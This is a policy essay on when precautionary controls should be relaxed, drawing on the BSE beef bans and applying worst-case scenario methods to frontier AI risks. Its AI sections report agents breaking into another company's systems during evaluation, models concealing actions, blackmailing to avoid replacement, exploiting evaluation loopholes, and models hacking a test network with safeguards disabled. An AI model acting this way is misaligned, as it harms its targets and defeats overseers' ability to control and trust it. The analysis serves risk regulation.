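A regulator that acts on incomplete evidence will sometimes choose a control that proves unnecessary or too weak. Under both the British and the European guidance on precaution, officials are supposed to review such controls later, but neither sets out how good the evidence must be before they can relax one.

### The duty to review

In the last of its six decision-making stages, HSE reviews its decisions after "a suitable interval". It asks whether the measure had the intended effect, whether the assumptions behind it were sound, and whether better data would have led to a better decision. The full effect may take years to appear, so HSE may at first check only whether companies have adopted the measure. It also encourages companies to collect monitoring data that HSE can use later.

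ILGRA wants departments to keep precautionary decisions under active review and to revisit them when new information reduces the uncertainty. In a note at the end of its paper, it adds that a department confident that research will reduce the uncertainty within a fixed time should consider committing in advance to a review at the end of that time, though the commitment is optional.

According to the European Commission's *Commission adopts Communication on Precautionary Principle* (2000), authorities should keep a precautionary measure as long as the science is incomplete or inconclusive and they still consider the risk too high to impose on society. They can therefore lift a control while the science is unsettled if they come to regard the risk as acceptable. If research confirms the hazard, the control can stay, but it no longer depends on precaution.

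The RPC suggests that departments may need to review a precautionary measure sooner than the five years common for secondary legislation. It expects good monitoring plans and wants the review to reassess the original decision to invoke the precautionary principle. It also cites Treasury guidance that anyone who has taken an expensive precaution should monitor the situation continually, build in specific review points and be ready to act quickly on better information.

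These duties set when officials must review a control, but not what findings would justify relaxing it. One possible standard comes from reversing HSE's two-part test for precaution. A control would lose its precautionary basis once there was no longer good reason to expect serious harm, or once scientists knew enough for an ordinary risk assessment. But a theory of harm can be very hard to refute, so the first might never happen. If the second happened, the control would be judged by the usual comparison of cost and risk, and might well be kept. When HSE discusses out-of-date good practice, the only result it mentions is that a higher standard may be appropriate.

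### When finding nothing counts as evidence

HSE accepts that a persistent absence of evidence of harm after a thorough search "may be indicative" of safety, though it does not treat this as proof. ILGRA is slightly firmer and tells departments to take such a result into account, but neither body says how much weight to give it.

The weight of a negative result depends on how likely the study was to detect the harm if it existed. Suppose scientists think there is a 20% chance that a substance is harmful, and a study that would detect the harm 95% of the time finds nothing. The chance that the substance is harmful falls to 0.2 × 0.05 ÷ (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8), or about 1.2%. If the study had only a 10% chance of detecting the harm, the same result would reduce the figure only to about 18%.

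Repeating a weak study can make up for its weakness, but only if the repeats are independent. It would take nearly 30 independent repeats to match the strong study. If they all had the same blind spot, even 100 would add very little. Counting human cases of BSE in 1989 had this blind spot because of the long incubation period.

### The beef-on-the-bone ban

In December 1997 the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), which advised the Government on BSE and related diseases, reviewed an experiment in which scientists had fed cattle large doses of infected tissue. The scientists had found infectivity in the dorsal root ganglia, clusters of nerve cells inside the bones of the spine. These stay with the bone when butchers cut off the meat. The scientists had also found signs of infectivity in the bone marrow of cattle that were already ill.

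SEAC offered ministers three options. They could publish the findings and let people decide for themselves, ban the sale of beef on the bone from cattle over six months old, or have officials supervise the boning of cattle slaughtered between 24 and 30 months. The agriculture minister, John Cunningham, announced on 3 December that he had chosen the ban. He told the Commons that butchers could not tell an animal's age from its meat, so a narrower rule would invite mistakes and cheating (Hansard, 1997). People ate only about 5% of their beef on the bone.

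The estimated risk was already very small. According to Hansard (2001), SEAC thought there was a 95% chance that the ganglia would cause no human cases and a 5% chance that they would cause one, but warned that the true number could be anywhere from 0 to 10. A 1 in 20 chance of one death across the whole population is a risk of about one in a billion to each person. A written answer in Hansard (1997) shows that officials also expected the risk to decline after 1998 as the cattle epidemic shrank, which was a good reason to set a review date from the start.

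The ban could remove only part of this risk, because most of the ganglia that reached consumers were attached to meat sold off the bone. The Agriculture and Rural Development Committee's *Inquiry into the ban on bone-in beef*, a 1999 Welsh Assembly report, reproduces the figures that England's Chief Medical Officer, Liam Donaldson, used. By those figures, the ban removed an estimated 24% of the risk, with a range of 10% to 45%.

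The cost is less certain. Opposition MPs put it at more than £170 million over two years, or £25 million to set up and £77 million a year to maintain. The next agriculture minister, Nick Brown, did not confirm either figure and said cost was not driving the policy (Hansard (1999)). He later told Parliament that nobody had estimated the industry's actual costs, because any estimate would depend on too many untestable assumptions (Hansard (2000)).

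HSE's gross disproportion test is a useful comparison for this ban, although it did not apply to it. The table uses a disproportion factor of 10 and a value of £1 million for each death prevented.

| | Central estimate | Top of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Human cases from one year's exposure to the ganglia | 0.05 | 11 |
| Share removed by the ban | 24% | 45% |
| Cases prevented by a year of the ban | 0.012 | About 5 |
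| Highest yearly cost the test would require | £120,000 | About £50 million |

If the ban cost £77 million a year, it would have failed the test even at the top of the range. Doubling the value of preventing a death, as HSE does for cancer, would have let it pass at the top of the range but not at the central estimate. The table leaves out bone marrow, for which SEAC had no figure.

### How the ban ended

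In January 1999 Donaldson advised ministers to keep the ban and review it six months after 1 February. SEAC had concluded that the risk was lower than a year earlier, but had not quantified it. Donaldson thought that removing a control was "a different order of decision" from imposing one, because it would reintroduce a hazard that the Government had eliminated. The Conservative MP Tom King objected in the Commons that no Chief Medical Officer could ever promise there was no risk, so a minister who waited for that promise would "wait in vain" (Hansard (1999)).

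Donaldson had named four matters for the review to examine. By July the results were mixed.

| Matter to review | What he found |
|---|---|
| BSE in cattle | About 2,215 new cases expected in 1999, compared with 173,391 before that year, but the decline had slowed |
| Enforcement of other controls | Few contaminated feed samples, but 11% of inspected farms had significant failures in identifying cattle or keeping records |
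| Human disease | 43 deaths so far, with forecasts from a few hundred to several million |
| Research | No second positive result for bone marrow, but more sensitive tests would take three to five years |

He seems to have been persuaded by the fact that, from 1 February 1999, every animal that could legally become food had been born after cattle feed was made safe. The Government had finally achieved this by 1 August 1996, and cattle over 30 months old could not enter the food chain. The main remaining source of infection was cows passing BSE to their calves. Government vets estimated that about 500 cattle infected in this way were alive and undetected, and that between 0.7 and 9.1 of them would be close enough to illness to be infectious when slaughtered. Donaldson called the extra risk from lifting the ban "tiny and unquantifiable in any meaningful way".

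Donaldson's Welsh counterpart, Ruth Hall, reached the opposite conclusion the same month. She thought the evidence had changed little since February, and wanted to see new estimates from Oxford epidemiologists. Scotland's Chief Medical Officer also preferred to wait. Roy Anderson, who led the Oxford group, had told the Agriculture and Rural Development Committee that in his personal opinion the ban could end immediately. Nobody had said beforehand what level of risk would be low enough to end the ban, so Donaldson and Hall had no agreed way to settle their disagreement.

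Brown accepted Donaldson's advice in September but waited so that the whole country could change the rule together. On 30 November the UK's four Chief Medical Officers gave him joint advice based on the latest Oxford estimates (Hansard, 1999). Retail sales became legal in England on 17 December (Hansard, 2000). The opposition claimed that the ten-week wait had cost the industry another £15 million.

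The ban on using beef bones in manufactured food stayed. Donaldson reasoned that bone marrow might still prove infectious, and that shoppers can see the bone in a rib of beef but not in a jar of baby food. A few negative results could not rule out infectious marrow. If ten infected animals are tested and none has infectious marrow, for example, the true proportion could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The 1997 regulations remained on the statute book in England and Wales until 2008, according to the catalogue entry for TSO's *The Beef Bones Regulations 1997* (1998).

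Counting human cases could not show whether lifting the retail ban was right, because the central estimate was that the ban would have prevented one case in about 80 years. Any useful review had to measure infection in cattle instead.

### The over-thirty-months rule

The rule that kept older cattle out of food was a much larger precaution. It took effect on 29 March 1996, nine days after the Government announced the first cases of variant CJD, which left little time for detailed modelling. The reasoning was simply that older cattle were more likely to have eaten infected feed. The Government paid farmers for the animals and destroyed them. This scheme was part of the nearly £1.5 billion it spent supporting the beef industry in 1997, and Brown expected the whole BSE crisis to cost taxpayers more than £4 billion.

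The rule used age as a rough substitute for date of birth, and this became less accurate every year. On 1 February 1999, every animal over 30 months old had been born before the feed was clean. By November 2005, this was true only of animals more than nine years and three months old. Younger cattle over 30 months old were still being condemned under the rule, though they had probably never eaten infected feed. A few animals born after August 1996 did develop BSE.

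The Food Standards Agency advised ministers in 2003 that testing could replace the rule, and the Government made the change in November 2005. Slaughterhouses could then sell meat from older cattle if the animal's brain tested negative. Cattle born before August 1996 remained excluded.

A test can miss infected animals, especially early in the infection, but people can also break a ban. The epidemiologist Christl Donnelly studied the risk from French beef sold in Britain, where the age rule also applied to imports. According to Hansard, she put the risk at essentially zero if everyone obeyed the rule. The agency's chairman thought 75% compliance was a reasonable assumption, and at that level the risk was of the same order as for British beef. At 75% compliance, a ban lets through a quarter of the infected older animals, which is more than a test that misses one in ten, provided that slaughterhouses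 test every animal.

Testing also helped to show how common BSE still was, which destroying the cattle mostly did not. As positive results became rarer, the Government relaxed the testing too, and in 2013 it stopped testing healthy cattle slaughtered for food.

### Conditions for relaxing a control

The two cases suggest five conditions that a regulator could set when it adopts a provisional control:

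1. **Name the uncertainty.** For beef on the bone, the important question was how many infectious cattle still reached the slaughterhouse. "Is beef safe?" would have been too broad for any study to answer.
2. **Choose a measurement that can answer it in time.** Donaldson's review included the pattern of human disease, but variant CJD probably takes at least five years to appear, so six months of new cases could not resolve anything. Several years later, Grist, in *Transmissible Spongiform Encephalopathy Risk Assessment*, still described the state of the British outbreak as uncertain. Surveys of cattle could give an answer much sooner.
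3. **Fix the threshold in advance.** If the medical officers had agreed in January 1999 to lift the ban once fewer than ten infectious cattle were likely to reach slaughter, the vets' estimate of 0.7 to 9.1 would have met the threshold. With a threshold of five, they would also have had to agree whether the middle or the top of the range counted.
4. **Relax in steps.** The Government began with retail sales, where people could see what they were buying. It was less consistent about restaurants. In February Brown had defended the ban by pointing out that diners could not know whether a stew contained bones, yet in December he lifted it for restaurants as well.
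5. **Keep a way to reimpose the control.** The original ban took effect 13 days after Cunningham announced it, so the law could move quickly. The warning sign would have to come from cattle, because by the time people fell ill they would have been eating infected food for years.

Officials may choose the wrong threshold and then feel bound by it. They should be able to change it if they learn something unexpected, but they ought to publish the reason. Otherwise they could keep moving the threshold to avoid an unpopular decision.

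### Must standards always be maintained?

HSE follows the principle that it should improve standards, or at least maintain them, whenever possible. The 1974 Act requires this only when new rules replace legislation older than the Act, but HSE applies it to its policies generally. A strict reading of the principle could prevent HSE from ever removing a precaution.

Much depends on whether "standards" means the controls or the protection people receive. The ban left about 76% of the original risk from the ganglia in place, because that share came from meat sold off the bone. Once the total risk had fallen by 24%, lifting the ban would leave people at least as safe as they had been under it in 1997. In Wales, BSE cases fell by 29% between 1997 and 1998. Donaldson believed the number of infected cattle entering food had fallen faster than the number of recorded cases.

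People in 1999 would be safer still with the ban in place, but the same reasoning would justify keeping every control that reduces risk at all, whatever it costs. A more workable baseline is the level of protection the regulator aimed for when it adopted the control. Against that baseline, removing the control does not reduce anyone's protection if the feared hazard turns out not to exist.

HSE could also avoid the problem by keeping provisional controls separate from established good practice. Good practice is supposed to reflect an earlier balancing of cost against risk, and nobody could have done that balancing properly for a control based on an assumed scenario. If the control becomes good practice, employers will have to keep following it and may never learn that it was meant to be temporary.

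### When a control prevents learning

A strict control can prevent people from gathering the evidence that would justify relaxing it. If nobody works with a new chemical, for example, doctors will never find out what it does to workers.

The beef controls largely avoided this problem because scientists could study the infection without exposing people. They fed infected tissue to cattle, and in 1999 government scientists surveyed older cattle that the thirty-month rule had excluded from food. For other hazards, a regulator could allow a small amount of closely supervised use, or study people in countries that have not adopted the control. HSE left some room for this kind of learning about carbon nanotubes by letting work continue under strict containment.

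Limited exposure is much better at revealing common harms than rare ones. If 300 people use a substance for a year and none of them dies from it, the annual risk of death could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. That is ten times HSE's upper limit for workers. A trial of that length would also miss a disease that takes 20 years to develop.

For a rare or slow harm, any realistic review period may be too short to settle the science. The regulator can still use the Commission's second condition and ask whether the remaining risk is too high to impose on society. It should say that it is answering this question, so that nobody mistakes a decision to accept the risk for a finding that there is no risk.

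## Defining a worst plausible case for frontier AI

Frontier AI could hurt people in many ways, and the evidence for each differs so much that a regulator would have to apply HSE's two-part test for precaution to each harm separately. The most serious harms under discussion include AI-assisted cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and loss of human control over AI systems.

The regulator must then choose a scenario for each harm that passes. One possible standard is the "worst plausible case" (not HSE's own phrase), meaning the most severe scenario that a stated and reviewed causal account supports.

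The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Officials faced a similar choice over BSE, but AI changes much faster. The report came out in February 2026, and newer models have already made much of its evidence on cyberattacks out of date.

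### Cyberattack

HSE accepts evidence, an analogy or a sound theory as good reason to expect serious harm, and there is evidence for cyberattack. Bengio and colleagues cite analyses in which AI companies found criminals and state-linked groups using AI tools in real attacks. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). AI mostly made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and the attackers exploited no new weaknesses.

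Earlier attacks indicate how severe the harm could be. In June 2024 criminals disabled the computers of Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments, and one hospital later found that a delayed test result had contributed to a patient's death. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread around the world from a Ukrainian accounting program and did about $10 billion of damage, by the White House's estimate. Theory is needed only for the claim that AI could let someone break into many well-defended organisations at once, because nobody has yet done that.

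HSE's other condition, that the harm is too uncertain for ordinary risk assessment, is harder to meet. Small attacks are common enough for insurers to price. The likelihood of a large attack on electricity or water supplies is much less certain, and so is the trend in attacks. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that, as recently as September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. The precautionary principle therefore applies to the rare, large attacks, and ordinary prevention is enough for the rest.

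### Biological weapons

Nobody has publicly documented a biological attack that depended on AI, so the evidence concerns what models know and what people have tried to do with them. In *Virology Capabilities Test*, Götting and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's model o3 answered laboratory troubleshooting questions more accurately than 94% of expert virologists did in their own specialities. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. According to Linford (2026), in *The attacks on Claude, caught and disclosed in daylight*, Anthropic has since described attempts to use its model Claude for bioweapons research.

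An AI model can answer questions well without enabling someone to do the work. In a trial in summer 2025, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks with either AI or only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the main sequence, so AI made no clear difference. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6. The trial used models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date.

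The historical analogies are mixed. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but failed to make effective biological weapons in the 1990s. Its failure could mean that practical skill is the main obstacle, and AI advice might remove part of that obstacle. It could also mean that advice would not have been enough. The 2001 anthrax letters in the United States killed five people, but the FBI concluded that an experienced government scientist had sent them.

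This harm passes both parts of HSE's test because experts can explain how AI might help cause it, but nobody can say with confidence how much it helps. Some of that uncertainty will be hard to remove. ASIS, an association of security professionals, quotes the international report's warning that researchers who study the subject risk breaking national security laws or weapons treaties, and that relevant data is often classified. Inside Privacy adds that the practical barriers to producing weapons leave substantial doubt about the real-world risk. Only 3% of 375 specialised biological AI tools had any safeguards, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

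### Loss of control

In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI considers control lost when people can no longer reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. The panel was assessing an incident from that summer, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It concluded that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue that goal and an environment that allowed its pursuit had come together outside a laboratory.

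The panel's immediate explanation was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. People stopped the agents, so the incident is evidence of a temporary loss of control but not of a permanent one.

Laboratory results are harder to interpret. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues put models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies, and some of the models blackmailed an executive who was about to replace them. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) criticised such research for relying on anecdotes, lacking proper control conditions and describing models' behaviour in terms of human motives. It compared the research to early studies that exaggerated how well apes could learn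 language.

The nearest analogy may be a computer worm. In 1988 a graduate student released a program that copied itself across the early internet much faster than he intended, and he could not stop it. The incident shows that software can escape its author's control, but it is little evidence that software would plan to avoid being stopped. For that claim, researchers rely on the theory that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, because it cannot achieve the goal if someone switches it off.

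| | Evidence | Analogy | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Real attacks and strong test results | Synnovis, NotPetya | Simultaneous attacks on many well-defended organisations |
| Biological weapons | Expert-level answers and attempted misuse, but no clear benefit to novices in a trial | Aum Shinrikyo, the anthrax letters | AI supplies the practical knowledge that attackers lack |
| Loss of control | Agents broke into a real company's systems | Computer worms | More capable agents resist human attempts to stop them |

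The RPC ranks recorded harm above analogy and analogy above theory, so cyberattack has the best support under its ranking. But the level of support for a harm also varies with its severity. Temporary loss of control has happened, while the support for permanent loss of control is almost entirely theoretical.

### What the Zero Energy test shows about real networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network without human help. AISI had not planted a route for them to find. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

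The network represented a fictional company with separate corporate, management and research systems. The models were given only the objective of gaining control of the research systems. Zorz reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) that the models tested hypotheses about the network's defences and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November.

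Three conditions made the task easier than attacking a real company through OpenAI's public service:

- **Safeguards off.** AISI disabled the protections that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking.
- **No active defenders.** The network had automatic security software, but no staff or AI system watched for intruders and responded.
- **Extra starting access.** A router error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking in from outside. They still had no login details.

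AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it did not work well in the simulation.

Other conditions may have made the result an underestimate, since a larger budget, better supporting software or a skilled human partner could have helped the models. AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

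Twelve successes in 12 runs mean that, with 95% confidence, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is at least 78%. But all 12 runs attacked the same network, so they provide almost no evidence of how success varies between networks. Estimating the success rate against British companies would require testing on perhaps dozens of different networks, including some with cloud services, real users and old equipment, all of which Zero Energy lacked.

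The lack of defenders is probably the most important limit. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on tasks about evading detection, barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. It also found that the model could exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. So a company whose staff notice an intruder and respond quickly may be much safer than the Zero Energy result suggests.

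The NCSC drew a similarly mixed conclusion, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. It warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that do not meet its basic standards. It expected such attacks to be detectable, though detection helps only if somebody responds in time.

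AISI's result also supports OpenAI's decision to give both models its highest cyber risk rating, "Critical". Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can either develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or devise and carry out a new attack strategy against hardened targets when given only a goal. Zero Energy is evidence for the second. A regulator who reads only the word "Critical" might wrongly assume that the models had broken into real power stations.

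### OpenAI's study of open-weight models

Turning off the safeguards, as AISI did, is most realistic for open-weight models. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and cannot take them back. Other people can then run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards.

Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI studied how dangerous someone could deliberately make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) estimates the greatest capability in biology and cybersecurity that a determined and technically skilled adversary could get from the model. It compares this with the capabilities of OpenAI's own closed model o3 and of open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

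Even the altered version of gpt-oss performed worse than o3, which was below the level OpenAI classed as "High" risk. The altered version may have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This is close to what HSE means by a credible scenario. The researchers made the scenario severe by assuming the worst about the attacker's intentions and access, but they limited it by measuring the capability instead of assuming it.

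The comparison with existing models is less reassuring. If every developer may release a model 10% more capable than the best one available, eight releases will more than double the capability that anyone can download, even if no single release seems important. A fixed threshold, such as OpenAI's "High" level, avoids this problem as long as the developer does not move it.

The result also applies only to gpt-oss. Open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capability by four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If that gap held, an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between March and June 2027. AISI warns that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps, but the NCSC also expects open-weight models to reach comparable capability during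 2027.

### Scenarios and safety margins in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are large-scale harms linked to those capabilities. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties are binding. BISI gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the European Commission's enforcement powers. The Code's safety chapter requires signatories to consider four risks: loss of control, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

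For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the AI model could lead to the harm. It decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, but must be able to defend the choice as appropriate. It then uses the scenarios to model the risk, tests the AI model, and estimates the likelihood and severity of the harm, in either numbers or words.

The developer also defines risk tiers in advance. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier that the model has not reached. When deciding whether the risk is acceptable, the developer adds a safety margin for three sources of error:

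- the model may become more capable after the assessment;
- the tests may have missed some of its ability;
- people may get round the safeguards, or the safeguards may fail.

Suppose a developer sets the threshold for a tier at a 50% success rate in simulated attacks, and its model scores 30%. The developer thinks better testing could raise the score by 10 percentage points, and that improvements before the next assessment could add another 15. The adjusted score is 55%, so the developer should treat the model as having reached the tier.

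The Code does not specify how large the margin should be or require a pair of scenarios like ILGRA's most likely and worst cases. It initially leaves both choices to the company that wants to sell the model. British chemical companies had a similar choice in the 1980s, and many left severe accidents out of their safety reports by calling them "non credible". Outside reviewers would therefore need to see the scenarios a developer rejected as well as those it used.

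### The cyber case at two levels

The table applies HSE's two levels, a "most likely" worst case and a "worst case possible", to AI-assisted cyberattack. The numbers of targets and the success rates are illustrative assumptions, because nobody has measured them on real networks.

| | "Most likely" worst case | "Worst case possible" |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A small criminal group with $20,000 for computing | A hostile state with skilled staff and a large budget |
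| Access to AI | An open-weight model, or an account from an illegal reseller | A stolen frontier model with no safeguards |
| Defences | Old systems exposed to the internet, and nobody watching at night | Well-maintained networks with staff who respond to alarms |
| Scale | About 120 targets, of which one in ten is compromised | 200 infrastructure operators at once; attackers get into a fifth of them, and staff stop half of those attacks |
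| Result | 12 organisations lose data or services, including a hospital supplier | 20 operators fail on the same day, including electricity and water companies |
| Possible harm | Weeks of disrupted treatment and a few deaths | Power cuts lasting days or weeks, and possibly thousands of deaths |

The first scenario stays close to recorded events. The $20,000 would pay for about 120 attempts at GPT-6.2 Astra's typical cost on Zero Energy, and the harm resembles that of several attacks like the one on Synnovis. The second combines capabilities that exist separately but are not known to have been used together on this scale. It has some official support, since the NCSC's *Cyber chief* forecasts AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years.

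Access is one of the most important assumptions. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker tried one request ten times and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed against Astra would be about 59%. But an attack needs many successful requests, similar attempts tend to fail for the same reason, and OpenAI may notice the pattern and restrict the account. It would therefore be unrealistic to assume either that the safeguards always work or that they never do.

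The two scenarios justify different controls.

| Control | "Most likely" worst case | "Worst case possible" |
|---|---|---|
| Taking unnecessary systems offline and patching others within hours | Strong case, because attackers mostly use known weaknesses | Strong case, but not enough alone |
| Offline backups and rehearsed recovery | Strong case | Strong case, along with ways to run essential services by hand |
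| Refusals and account monitoring | Useful against people who use the developer's service | Little use after a theft |
| Guarding model weights against theft by states | Weak case, because the criminals do not need stolen weights | Strong case |
| Withholding the weights of the most capable models | Enough to give defenders time to prepare | Strong case until infrastructure operators can withstand such models |

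Patching and backups are worth having in both scenarios, so officials can require them without first deciding which is more realistic. Guarding weights against a foreign intelligence service is expensive, and the case for it depends much more on the severe scenario. A regulator that requires it should say that it is relying on that scenario, because evidence that infrastructure can survive the attack described there would then be a reason to relax the control. The scenarios would also help explain developers' own restrictions and pauses.

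### Harms with no upper bound

The severe cyber scenario has natural limits, because the number of electricity companies is limited and engineers can estimate how long restoring power would take. But some proposed scenarios for biological weapons and loss of control end in human extinction. If the loss includes everyone who might have lived afterwards, it has no obvious upper limit.

This makes the comparison of cost with risk unworkable. For the present world population of about 8 billion, with a disproportion factor of 10, £1 million for each death prevented and an assumed probability of 1, the gross disproportion test would require spending up to £80 quadrillion, or roughly 900 years of world economic output. Using a realistic probability may not help, because the expected loss can be infinite if the probability of a disaster falls too slowly as its size increases, as the economist Martin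 Weitzman showed in a 2009 paper on climate change.

As a simplified example, suppose the chance of an accident that kills at least 1,000 people is 1% a year. An analyst calculates the expected number of deaths but caps the deaths counted from any one accident, so a larger accident counts as if it had killed only the capped number.

| Cap on deaths | If each tenfold increase in deaths is ten times less likely | If each tenfold increase is only about three times less likely |
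|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 79 a year | 620 a year |
| 8 billion | 169 a year | 57,000 a year |

In the middle column, raising the cap from 1 million to the world population roughly doubles the result. In the last column, it multiplies the result by about 90, so the result there depends mostly on the cap. Nobody has the data to determine which column describes AI.

One way to set a limit is to require a reviewed causal chain, in which someone writes down each step from the model to the harm and other experts check the evidence for each. The scenario ends at the last step with reasonable support. The steps with the weakest evidence differ between harms. For biological weapons, the later steps are well understood because natural epidemics show how disease spreads. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people. The doubtful steps are the earlier ones, in which someone has to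 make the weapon. For loss of control, agents have already broken out of a test and into another company, but there is little evidence for the later steps, in which nobody can stop them.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated probabilities for such a chain in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He divided the argument into six claims, the first being that people will be able to build sufficiently capable agents by 2070, and gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true. His figures were 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that splitting an argument into many stages tends to lower the total, because people rarely assign any stage a probability close to 1. Multiplying cautious estimates has the opposite problem,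 and both are reasons to use the chain more for finding weak steps than for calculating a total.

A time limit is simpler. The regulator considers only what could happen before the next review, perhaps in six months, which rules out scenarios that depend on technology decades away. But a time limit works poorly for irreversible decisions. Someone who publishes a model's weights today cannot withdraw them at the review, so the assessment would have to cover the whole period in which people might use them.

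The regulator could also start from present capability and add a margin, much as the EU Code does. This ties the scenario to measurements, but Zero Energy shows how large the margin might have to be. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved the network, and by November GPT-6.2 Astra solved it every time. A margin that covered only gradual improvement would have been too small within four months. The measurements may also understate capability, because Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

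These methods work better together. The causal chain identifies the possible harm, capability tests show which steps a model can already help with, and the margin covers what it may do before the next review. On present evidence, the worst plausible case for biological weapons could include a pandemic, with past pandemics as a rough guide to its size. For loss of control, it might be agents that spread through many organisations' computers and disrupt essential services for weeks before people remove them. Extinction would be outside both cases, but the regulator should record why, and what evidence would change that decision, such as agents that kept running on outside computers despite a determined effort to remove them.

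### The dispute over extreme scenarios

Some researchers think extreme scenarios should have very little influence on policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there are no similar past events and no established theory from which to estimate the probability of extinction. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which they do not think can justify costly restrictions. Both later contributed to the international report on AI safety, so their doubts about extinction estimates do not mean they dismiss AI risks in general.

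*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, because nobody knows whether its true probability is above zero. It also warns that strict limits on who may develop AI could concentrate power in a few companies and leave society more fragile. This is similar to HSE's point that banning one solvent can lead people to use a worse one. The paper instead favours measures that make society resilient to many kinds of failure.

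Others think it would be reckless to exclude the extreme cases. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), warn that society might be unable to control autonomous systems that pursue undesirable goals, and that the result could include human extinction. On this view, waiting for recorded harm is a mistake because the first clear evidence might come too late to act on.

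Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that people can expect a much more intelligent system to defeat them without knowing how it would do so. Someone playing chess against a far stronger program cannot predict its moves but can predict that it will win. If they are right, requiring a reviewed causal chain is dangerous, because reviewers would reject a scenario for lacking details that no human could supply.

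The chess comparison is weaker than it looks. People are confident the program will win because they know the rules and have seen it win thousands of games. AI systems have no such record of taking control from humans, who can also cut off a system's electricity or refuse to connect it to anything important. But a regulator cannot rely on those options without testing them, especially if businesses and hospitals come to depend on systems they would have to switch off.

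Much of the disagreement is about whether smaller failures will give enough warning. The Hugging Face incident partly supports both sides. It was a warning, people stopped the agents, and better basic security might have prevented it, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on resilience. But it happened during an evaluation, when developers are supposed to find problems safely, so testing before release may not keep early failures harmless. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that future systems will stay controllable.

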